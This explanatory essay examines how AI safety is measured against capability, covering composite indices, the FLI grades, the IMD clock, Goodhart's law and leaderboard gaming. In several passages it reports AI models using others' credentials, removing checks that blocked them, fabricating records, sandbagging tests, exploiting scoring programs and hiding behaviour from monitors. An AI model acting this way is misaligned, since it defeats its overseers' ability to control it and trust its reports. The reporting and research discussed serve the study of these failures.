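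Companies also look for failures on purpose. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour in its models. Infobae reports that these audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. The agents would probably find more with twice the computing power, even if the models stayed the same. OpenAI cautions that the findings depend on the agents' access and resources and don't show how often such behaviour occurs in real use. A company that searches hard and publishes what it finds will look worse on a simple count of failures than one that never searches.

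A rate from a random sample is more informative, because the researchers know how many cases they examined. OpenAI used random samples to estimate how often its models reason about grading and oversight. Automatic checks followed by human review found such reasoning in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its programming tool Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn against comparing the two rates, which come from different models. If OpenAI repeated the measurement each month with the same checks, the rate would not rise merely because more people used the product. The checks could still miss cases, and reasoning about grading and oversight isn't harmful in itself.

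Counts and rates are little help in estimating the risk of disasters that haven't happened. Three years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to 63% a year. There are other reasons to think the true figure is far lower, but a clean record of three years is only weak evidence for that.

### Capability tests can also underestimate

Ability tests have a similar weakness when they are used to show what a model can't do. A model may fail because the tester wrote a poor prompt, left out a tool it needed or gave it too little time. "This model can't help anyone build a weapon" is a claim about every possible attempt, so it is as hard to establish as a claim that a model is safe. By contrast, a single working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail. The difficulty depends more on whether a claim covers every attempt or only one than on whether it concerns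 safety or capability.

Models might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that models could sandbag to hide dangerous capabilities, either on human instructions or on their own, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. There is some evidence that this can happen. In a test of o3 designed to detect deliberate underperformance, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the rate of misaligned actions rose from 1.7% late in capability training to 10.8% in the released model.

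Developers and users tend to correct underestimates of ordinary abilities, such as programming. Developers want high scores, so they work hard to find the best prompts, and one user who gets the model to succeed can show that a score was too low. But a developer may prefer a low score for a dangerous ability, and the first person to prove it wrong may be an attacker. An underestimate also makes the safety margin look too large, since the protection a model needs depends on what it can do.

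## What happens when the indicators are combined into one number?

A single measure of whether AI safety is keeping up with capability has to combine figures in different units, such as staff counts and test scores. The usual method is a composite indicator, which rescales and weights several figures and combines them into one number. Governments and international bodies have long compared countries this way. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the result. Most of the steps involve a choice that can change the rankings.

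### Dividing safety by capability

The simplest composite divides a safety figure by a capability metric. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the best-known capability metrics rose by very different factors. The ECI rose from 125.8 to 150, a factor of 1.19, while the 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, a factor of 61. Over roughly the same period, McAleese's count of people working on AI safety rose from 400 to about 1,100, a factor of 2.75. The two models came out about two and a half years apart, and the two counts are about three years apart.

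Safety staff per unit of capability therefore changed by a factor of 2.75 / 1.19 = 2.3 on the first measure and 2.75 / 61 = 0.045 on the second. It either more than doubled or fell about 22-fold, for the same people and the same two models. Other ways of writing down the same capability data give still other answers:

| Measure of capability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change in safety staff per unit of capability |
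|---|---|---|---|
| ECI as published | 125.8 | 150 | × 2.3 |
| ECI with 120 subtracted from every score | 5.8 | 30 | × 0.53 |
| Time horizon in minutes | 3.5 | 214 | × 0.045 |
| Time horizon in doublings of one minute | 1.8 | 7.7 | × 0.64 |
| Time horizon in doublings of one second | 7.7 | 13.6 | × 1.6 |

The first ratio is meaningless because the ECI's zero is arbitrary. If Epoch AI had set the zero 120 points higher, safety staff per unit of capability would have fallen by nearly half over the same period. Subtracting more than about 112 points from every score changes the result from "safety is gaining" to "safety is losing".

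The time horizon has a true zero, so the 22-fold fall in the ratio would be the same in hours or weeks. But it would mean that safety staffing has become 22 times less adequate only if the number of researchers needed grew in proportion to the horizon, and nobody has shown that it does. Counting the horizon in doublings instead brings back the arbitrary zero. The ratio then falls by about a third if the count starts from one minute and rises by more than half if it starts from one second.

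### Which averages are meaningful?

The problem with the first ratio involves scale types. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Letter grades, for example, rank a B above a C and a C above a D, but they don't show whether the two gaps are equal. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the gaps are comparable but the zero is arbitrary. On a ratio scale, such as headcounts, dollars or minutes, zero means none of the quantity, so it makes sense to call one value twice another.

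Ebert and Welsch, two economists at the University of Oldenburg, worked out what this means for averages. In *Meaningful environmental indices*, Ebert and Welsch (2004) call an index meaningful if its rankings stay the same under any permissible change of units. They had already warned in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* (2003) that many environmental indicators in practical use could give contradictory results.

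Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives an example from Dutch pollution data. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have gone down. If phosphorus is measured in a unit a tenth the size, its figures become 3,060 and 3,100. The mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650, and pollution seems to have gone up.

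The geometric mean avoids this. For two numbers it is the square root of their product, which fell from 253.5 to 249.0 in the original units and from 801.6 to 787.4 in the new ones. Changing the unit for phosphorus multiplied both years' values by √10, which can't affect their order. The general results are:

| Indicators | Permissible changes | Average that keeps its rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio scales with separate units | Multiply each indicator by its own factor | Weighted geometric mean |
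| Interval scales with a common unit | Multiply all by the same factor, and shift each zero separately | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| Interval scales with separate units | Multiply and shift each indicator separately | None |
| An interval scale and a ratio scale with separate units | Multiply both separately, and shift the zero of the first | None |

In the last two cases, the only index that keeps its rankings when the units change is one that uses a single indicator. Welsch's example of the last case is a water-quality index that combines temperature with the weight of pollutants. The ECI and a headcount are the same kind of pair, so changing the units can change the rankings from any average of them. If equal steps on the ECI don't represent equal gains, as its critics argue, the ECI is an even weaker scale and the problem is worse.

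A committee could avoid this problem by agreeing to use the ECI exactly as Epoch AI publishes it. The combined index would then rank every year unambiguously, but the ranking would partly reflect Epoch AI's choice of zero. An index that is meaningful in this technical sense can also still be useless, as the 22-fold fall shows.

Indicators can be combined properly when the exchange rate between them is known. A kiloton of phosphorus over-fertilises water about as much as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so scientists can convert one into the other and add them up, whatever units they are measured in. They do the same with greenhouse gases. To do this for AI, we would need to know how much expected harm one more safety researcher prevents and how much one more point of capability adds, and hardly anyone with those figures would need a composite indicator.

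Using ranks instead of values looks like a way out, but it can lead to contradictions. Welsch gives invented levels of three pollutants in three periods:

| | Pollutant 1 | Pollutant 2 | Pollutant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Period 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Period 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Two of the three pollutants rise between periods 1 and 2, and two rise between periods 2 and 3, so a rule that adds up ranks shows pollution increasing each time. But two of the three are lower in period 3 than in period 1, so the same rule shows a decrease when those two periods are compared directly. An annual safety report built on ranks could likewise show safety declining every year but improving over the whole period.

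### Choosing indicators and filling gaps

The OECD handbook advises anyone building a composite to start from a definition of the concept rather than from whatever data are available. It gives the example of an innovation index that combines research spending with the number of new products. If the index is supposed to measure performance, it should include only the number of new products, or new products per unit of spending. An AI safety index that adds the number of researchers to refusal rates has the same fault, because a company could raise its score by hiring twice as many researchers to achieve the same refusal rate.

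The next step is to deal with missing data, which is a serious problem when developers choose what to publish. Most methods for filling gaps assume that whether a value is missing has nothing to do with the value itself. The handbook gives income as a counterexample, because people with high incomes are less likely to report them, and notes that no statistical test can detect this pattern. Whether developers publish a safety result may well depend on the result too.

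Suppose a company scores 90 and 80 on two safety tests and doesn't publish its score of 20 on a third. Its true average is 63. An index that averages only the published scores gives it 85, and one that replaces the missing score with an industry average of 60 gives it 77. Both reward the company for withholding the result. An index that counts the missing score as zero gives it 57, which is closer to the true average here but would be badly unfair to a company that had never run the test.

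The handbook also recommends checking how the indicators relate to one another before combining them. Its example is the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations built from eight indicators such as patents, internet access and years of schooling. Among the 23 countries, technology exports had a correlation of −0.11 with the rest of the index. The other seven indicators were more strongly correlated with one another than all eight were.

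That doesn't settle whether exports should stay in the index, because they may be a poor indicator, or technological achievement may have parts that don't rise together. Safety indexes have the same problem, since models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. If an index includes tests of both, gains on one are partly offset by losses on the other, whereas an index with only one test would reward models for refusing too little or too much.

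### How a newcomer can reverse a ranking

Before adding indicators with different units, builders rescale them. A common method, min-max rescaling, gives the lowest observed value 0 and the highest 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Suppose an index gives equal weight to a company's score on a refusal test and the size of its safety staff. Companies A, B and C are in the first edition, and D joins in the second:

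| Company | Refusal score | Safety staff | Index without D | Index with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% | 60 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| C | 40% | 40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| D | 50% | 220 | – | 0.63 |

B is well ahead of A in the first edition but behind A in the second, although neither company has changed. D's large staff causes the reversal. Without D, staff numbers run from 20 to 60 and refusal scores from 40% to 80%, so one extra employee raises the index as much as one percentage point on the test. With D, staff numbers run from 20 to 220, and an extra employee raises the index only as much as a fifth of a point, even though the official weights are still 50% each.

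Welsch considers rescaling by the observed minimum and maximum unsuitable for comparisons over time, because both can change whenever new data arrive. Standardising, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, has the same problem. The problem is especially relevant to AI, where a new model may outperform every earlier one.

Fixed reference points, such as 0 for no staff and 1 for 500, would stop new companies from reversing the order of existing ones. But someone has to choose the 500, and that choice determines how much staff numbers count relative to test scores, just as D did. A geometric mean of the original figures puts B ahead of A with or without D. It treats doubling the staff as equal to doubling the refusal score, which is a clear rule, but there is no special reason to believe it.

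### Who sets the weights?

The OECD handbook calls weights essentially value judgements, whichever method produces them. To show how much they matter, it calculates the Technology Achievement Index with five sets of weights. Finland ranks first every time. Korea ranks fifth when all eight indicators have equal weight. It ranks second when the weights are based on experts' comparisons of pairs of indicators, a method that gives more weight to technology exports and science students. Norway ranks anywhere from 5th to 16th out of 23 countries.

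Norway's best result comes from a method called "benefit of the doubt", which gives each country the weights that suit it best. This is diplomatically useful because no government can complain that other weights would have given it a higher score. Using the method to compare AI companies could mean judging one mainly on its published policies and another mainly on its test results, so it would be a poor way to find out which is safer.

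Equal weights are the most common choice, but they are also a judgement. If an index gives equal weight to a domain with ten indicators and a domain with four, each indicator in the smaller domain counts two and a half times as much as one in the larger. Overlapping indicators cause a similar distortion. One index of electronic business in the handbook includes both the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which have a correlation of 0.88, so it nearly counts the same thing twice.

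Statistical methods can derive weights from the data, but only when the indicators are correlated. Capability benchmarks mostly are, so the ECI doesn't need hand-chosen weights. Safety benchmarks are much less correlated, so people have to choose the weights.

### What an average can hide

An arithmetic mean lets high scores on some tests compensate for a failure on another. Suppose one model scores 90, 90 and 0 on tests of three kinds of safety, and another scores 60, 60 and 60. Both have a mean of 60, but if the zero is on a test of whether the model refuses to help with biological weapons, few people would call the models equally safe.

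The geometric mean of the second model's scores is still 60, but for the first model it is

(90 × 90 × 0)^(1/3) = 0.

The Human Development Index, which compares living standards across countries, has moved from an arithmetic to a geometric average. *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) gives several reasons for such a change, including that a geometric average penalises uneven scores and that further gains on a strong indicator add less to the combined score. According to the OECD handbook, a geometric average also gives countries more incentive to improve their weakest areas.

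However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to changes near zero. If the first model's worst score rises from 0 to 1, its geometric mean jumps from 0 to 20. Raising that score from 1 to 10 adds only another 23 points. A tiny and perhaps accidental improvement can therefore change the index more than anything else the developer does. High scores can also still compensate for a low one, as long as the low one is above zero. A model with scores of 100, 100 and 22 has a geometric mean of about 60, the same as the even model.

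The handbook concludes that neither average is suitable if a gain in one area should never make up for a loss in another. It describes methods that compare countries one indicator at a time, but these become slow to compute when there are many countries. A simpler option for AI would be to set a minimum standard for each kind of safety and fail any model that missed one, however well it did elsewhere.

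### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The best-known grades for AI companies come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

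Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies, each covering the domains closest to their own field. They gave one grade per company and domain, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores:

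| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | D− |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | D− | C− | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C− | D− | D |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | D+ | D− | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | D+ | D | D |
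| Overall score | | 2.66 | 2.28 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Overall grade | | C+ | C | D+ | D− | F |

Very little of the index concerns how models behave in tests. Only four of the 37 indicators are sets of safety benchmarks, all in the current-harms domain. One set comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit whose online dashboard includes its own safety index covering refusals, calibration, honesty under pressure and resistance to misuse. If reviewers had weighted the nine indicators in that domain equally, the four sets together would have made up 7% of the overall score. Most of the rest measures what companies do, promise or disclose. It is reasonable to grade companies on their conduct, but a C+ for Anthropic doesn't mean that Claude is safer than ChatGPT.

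The averages hide some large differences. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparations for extreme risks from future systems. Meta ranks fourth overall, but Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese company Z.ai both did better on current harms. Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety. If an F counts as 0, a geometric mean of the grades would give all six an overall score of 0.

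#### How firm is the ranking?

Anthropic would rank first under most weightings. It has the highest score in five domains and the same letter grade as OpenAI in the sixth, risk assessment, where OpenAI is slightly ahead. OpenAI would come first only if the weights counted little besides risk assessment. The order lower down depends more on the weights. Alibaba Cloud is ahead of xAI overall, but xAI got better grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks, so an index of those two domains alone would put xAI ahead. Z.ai's score of 0.88 is too close to Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 for their order to mean anything.

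Letter grades also make small differences look large. The institute evidently rounds scores down, because Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+ although a B− starts at 2.7. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, 0.02 below the C+ boundary. If five reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer raising OpenAI's grade by a single step in one domain would add a little over 0.01 to its overall score, so two such changes would probably have restored the C+.

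Some of the apparent change since the last edition could also come from changes to the index itself. The institute added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military uses of AI, and the panel gained a new member. Neither change is large, but the score shifted by only a few hundredths of a point, so they could explain part of it.

The OECD handbook recommends publishing a margin of uncertainty with each rank. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers all gave OpenAI about a C or were split between a B and a D. Publishing the range of grades for each domain, without naming reviewers, would be a considerable improvement and take very little work.

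#### Judgements built into the indicators

The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's views. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely. Someone who thinks such a ban would be dangerous or unworkable would not count the endorsement as a sign of safety. These are only two of the ten indicators in one domain, so they can't explain the overall ranking, but they illustrate the handbook's point about value judgements.

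Letting reviewers set their own weights has an advantage, though. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well on paper but that the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement. A fixed formula would give Meta points for the policy and might not account for the possibility that people are afraid to use it. An expert can see that enforcing the agreement undermines the policy. However, nobody can repeat the expert's calculation, and two reviewers who agree on the evidence may still give the same company different grades because they care about different things.

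The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims independently and that it finds it hard to distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure. It also accepts that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm that AI already does.

### The AI Safety Clock

The *AI Safety Clock* from IMD, a business school in Switzerland, combines even more into one figure. It expresses the danger from "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" as a number of minutes to midnight. IMD uses this term for highly capable AI systems that act outside human control and could cause significant harm. The clock is modeled on the Doomsday Clock, which began as a warning about nuclear war.

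IMD (2025) lists the first four settings and the main reasons for each:

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid advances in language models, early signs of AI agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | Better agents, growing military use |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap open models, more agents, deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5, agents in large companies, an AI arms race |

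By September 2026 the clock stood at 18 minutes. The evidence comes from a dashboard that tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, along with desk research and expert opinion. IMD's team considers how sophisticated AI systems are, how independently they act and how far they can affect the physical world. It also assesses regulation and companies' safety policies, which can slow the clock or turn it back. The methodology section of the clock's website describes these factors but gives no formula or weights for converting them into minutes.

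The clock is at most an ordinal scale, meaning that the people who set it consider 18 minutes worse than 20. A fall from 29 to 18 doesn't mean that the danger has risen by any particular percentage. Extending the first year's pace of nine minutes in a straight line would have put midnight at the end of 2027, but IMD explicitly rejects such predictions.

The clock also combines capability and safety into one number, so nobody can use it to compare them. A stronger model moves the hand forward and a good law moves it back. If the hand stays still for a year, nothing may have happened, or a large advance in capability may have been offset by an equally large advance in regulation. IMD's written explanations are far more useful than the time. The explanation of the latest setting mentions four major models released within 25 days and the European Union's first enforcement of its AI law. The clock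 moved forward, so the model releases evidently outweighed the enforcement, but the two-minute change doesn't show by how much.

IMD argues that combining several independent assessments is usually more accurate than relying on one, and less risky when nobody knows which method is best. This is true of estimates that people can later check, such as election forecasts. The argument is harder to apply to the clock, because no future event would show whether 18 minutes had been more accurate than 15.

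### The case for a single grade

People who build composites are usually aware of these problems and think the result is still worth having. The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute between "aggregators", who believe that a summary figure can capture something real and attract the attention of the press and politicians, and "non-aggregators", who would publish a good set of indicators without combining them. Non-aggregators object mainly that the weights are arbitrary.

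Few people will read evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. A grade is easy to report, and a company that gets a lower grade than its rival has to explain itself. The Future of Life Institute says its index makes scattered commitments and claims comparable. Without such an index, companies mostly vouch for their own safety, so even imperfect grades from outsiders are an improvement.

A composite can also lead to better data. The handbook quotes the United Nations' defence of the Human Development Index, which was that no index can be better than its data, but that this is a reason to improve the data. In AI, a company that loses marks for not publishing its whistleblowing policy could publish it in an afternoon, and outsiders could then check whether the policy is any good.

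These arguments support publishing a grade as an introduction to the evidence, but they give less support for relying on it, because many readers will never read further. The OECD itself warns that people easily and often misinterpret composite indexes when they can't see how the numbers were produced. The Future of Life Institute deals with this fairly well by printing the six domain grades directly below the overall one and publishing its evidence. IMD's clock shows one time for everything, which gives readers much less information for interpreting it.

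Neither composite can show whether safety is keeping up with capability. The clock combines the two, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies against standards that don't depend on how powerful their models are. A company could keep its C+ with the same safeguards even if its models became ten times as dangerous, unless the reviewers raised the standard for a C+.

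## What happens when the indicators become targets?

Publishing a grade gives companies a reason to improve it, and the easiest way to do that may not make anything safer. The same is true of a staffing quota, a benchmark score in a funding contract, or any other indicator tied to a reward.

The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the 1970s, he noticed that statistical relationships involving the money supply broke down most badly for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) concluded that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now quote a simpler version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

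A target can damage the work as well as the indicator that measures it. According to Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts whatever it is supposed to monitor. Some American police departments, for example, were under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other burglaries, which improved the department's figures. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many of these burglars confessed to crimes they hadn't committed. The statistic became less accurate, and the courts gave the lightest sentences to the burglars who confessed to the most crimes.

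### Four ways a target can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of luck. A test score is partly real ability or safety and partly noise, so choosing the top scorer also selects for lucky noise. If the two parts are independent and both follow a bell curve, then

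expected real excess = observed excess × V(real) / (V(real) + V(noise)),

where each *V* is a variance and "excess" means the distance above average. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, which average 70 on a safety test, and releases the one that scored 80. If the real differences between versions have the same variance as the noise, only half of the ten extra points are expected to be real, and a fresh test should give the winner about 75. With a longer test that cuts the noise to a quarter of the real variance, eight of the ten points should be real.

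*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests this is the easiest form of the problem to correct, because anyone who knows the variances can adjust for it. Manheim and Garrabrant say it can't be avoided with an imperfect measure. Both are right, because the formula gives the average correction but can't show which version's score was inflated by luck. The harm is also limited, since the version with the highest score is still the best bet.

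That changes if the measure is occasionally wrong by a very large amount. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when the gap between measure and goal has a long-tailed distribution, pushing the measure higher can harm the goal. Suppose one version in 1,000 exploits a bug in the scoring program and gets 100, while no other version gets above 95. A developer who tries ten versions has about a 1% chance of picking one that cheats, but a developer who tries 10,000 will almost certainly pick one.

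In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones. Among chatbots that refuse between 60% and 90% of the dangerous requests on some list, those with higher scores are probably safer. But to reach 100%, a developer might have to make the model so cautious that it won't tell a parent what to do when a child has swallowed bleach. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than the effect of luck because the change can be sharp. Data on ordinary chatbots wouldn't show where the relationship fails.

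Causal Goodhart occurs when people act on a correlation without knowing its cause. Suppose AI companies with many safety staff have had fewer accidents, because cautious managers both hire safety staff and delay risky releases. A government then requires every company to make safety staff 10% of its workforce. Less cautious companies hire the staff but still don't delay risky releases. The new staff may still prevent some accidents, but fewer than one would predict from the correlation.

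Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with different aims from the person who set the target. The same companies could meet the 10% rule by giving existing engineers new job titles. If the rule instead required good results on three safety tests of their choice, they could run ten and report the best three. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the "cobra effect", named after a story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A company that earned credit for every flaw it fixed would likewise have less reason to avoid creating flaws.

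### Optimising against a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the most careful measurements of Goodhart's law in AI, though the models it tested are now very old. The paper studies reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers train chatbots to get high grades from a reward model, so the grade is a proxy for what people prefer that is used as a target.

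Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

They tried two methods. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy grade. In reinforcement learning, the grades change the model itself. The gain in gold score, *R*, fitted these formulas:

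best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here *d* is how far the optimised answers have moved from what the model would originally have written. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number α reflects how much the gold score gains at first, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain.

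Both curves rise and then fall. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve would peak at d = α/2β = 2 and return to zero at d = α/β = 4. For large *n*, d² is about ln n − 1, so the peak would come at about 150 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the one the proxy scored highest would be no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then fit the results of a test with *n* as high as 60,000.

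Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the real score, because under the regressional formula the real score always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal mechanism. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of typical answers but not of extremely long ones. Larger reward models and more data both reduced the problem.

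The experiment treated the gold model's verdict as the truth, so it doesn't capture the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger ones. Models have since become much better at exploiting scoring programs, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

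*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in training methods that don't use a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the effect depends on the amount of preference data.

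Safety monitors face the same risk. A model trained not to set off a monitor may learn to hide bad behaviour from it, which would make an absence of alerts weaker evidence that the model behaves well.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Companies can also raise a score by trying often enough. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard influential in the press and the AI industry, members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on two million of these contests and found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

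To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be luck. If 27 identical copies had 95% margins of that size, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Meta's versions presumably differed too, so it may have found a better model as well as benefited from luck. The paper's simulations don't settle how much companies gain, because the paper reports a benefit of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

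Companies that enter more model versions also collect more of the public's questions, which they can use for training. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a closely related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

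Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and give the organisers credit for a difficult job. The case against private testing doesn't depend on trusting a competitor, because anyone could repeat the test with identical copies of a model.

### Are safety indicators easier to game?

People tend to discover that a capability score is inflated when they use the product. Suppose a company claims that its model completes 80% of programming tasks and the true figure is 60%. A customer who gives it 100 tasks will see about 40 failures instead of 20, and will probably complain within a week. Now suppose the company claims that the model leaks confidential data once in a million uses and the true figure is once in 20,000. A customer who uses it 1,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing no leak. A leak may also harm somebody who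 never bought the product.

Indicators of effort are even easier to inflate. Customers can't tell from using a chatbot whether its developer has relabelled 50 engineers as safety staff, and outsiders couldn't establish whether OpenAI had kept its pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. A company can also engage in safetywashing without inflating any number.

Capability benchmarks, however, attract far more money and pressure than safety benchmarks do. A top score can bring customers, investors and recruits. The best-documented cases of gaming involve capability benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena. Developers also competed hard on SWE-bench Verified before its faults and leaked problems became known. Few companies gain much from a record score on a jailbreak test, and most don't publish one.

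Capability metrics are therefore probably gamed more at present, but safety indicators would be easier to game if as much depended on them. A safety test that has been reliable while nobody had much reason to cheat could become unreliable as soon as a law made a model's release conditional on the score.

### Hospital waiting times in England

Targets can still do a lot of good. From 2001, the British government gave each public health organisation in England a star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers with poor ratings risked public embarrassment and the sack. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror" and describe both its successes and the cheating that went with them:

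| Target | Reported improvement | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend less than four hours in the department | The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them in time |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | The lowest rates rose from about 40% to nearly 70% | A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes |
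| Nobody waits more than a year for a planned admission | Almost nobody did by March 2003 | Auditors found evidence of deliberate misreporting at three of 41 hospital trusts |

The rest of the United Kingdom had no star ratings, which makes it a useful comparison. In March 2003, 10% of patients on waiting lists in Scotland had waited more than a year, compared with 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. England's ambulance target had existed since 1996, but performance jumped only once the target counted towards the star ratings.

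Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine. In patient surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. The official figure rose from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004/05. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that waits did get shorter, though by less than the hospitals reported. In a passage quoted by LSE, Bevan's university, the journalist Nicholas Timmins had no doubt that the approach worked.

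One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 people lost their sight over two years as a result.

The hospital results support some AI targets more than others. Patients want shorter waits for their own sake. A deadline for fixing serious security flaws would be similar, because meeting it honestly makes the system safer. A quota of safety researchers is further from the goal, because a company could meet it without making its systems any safer. Either target could also draw people away from work that nobody measures, as happened with the eye patients.

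The level of the target matters too. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so factory managers learned to exceed the plan only slightly. An AI company that had to cut its failure rate by a tenth every year would have a similar reason to hold back some improvements. A fixed standard avoids this but gives companies already above it no reason to stay there. If the law required 10% of research computing to go to safety, a company spending 15% might cut back.

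### Protections and their costs

Evaluators can keep test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but then outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. Testing a model on its developer's own servers also sends the developer the questions. Chatbot Arena has this problem because a company that supplies its model this way can collect every question the model receives.

Secret questions also don't prevent a company from testing 27 versions of a model and publishing only the highest score, which may partly reflect luck. Singh and colleagues would require the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. These rules would be easy to enforce, though companies might submit fewer experimental models if every poor result became public. An evaluator could also retest the winner on fresh questions and publish only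 the second score, which would remove the benefit of luck but require another test.

Developers could also change the indicators regularly. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers divided reinforcement learning into *k* rounds and trained a new reward model on fresh human judgements for each, the final gold score would rise by βd log k. Four rounds would add twice as much as two, and 16 would double the gain again. The calculation relies on simplifying assumptions, and the gain must stop growing at some number of rounds. Fresh judgements also wouldn't remove the regressional effect.

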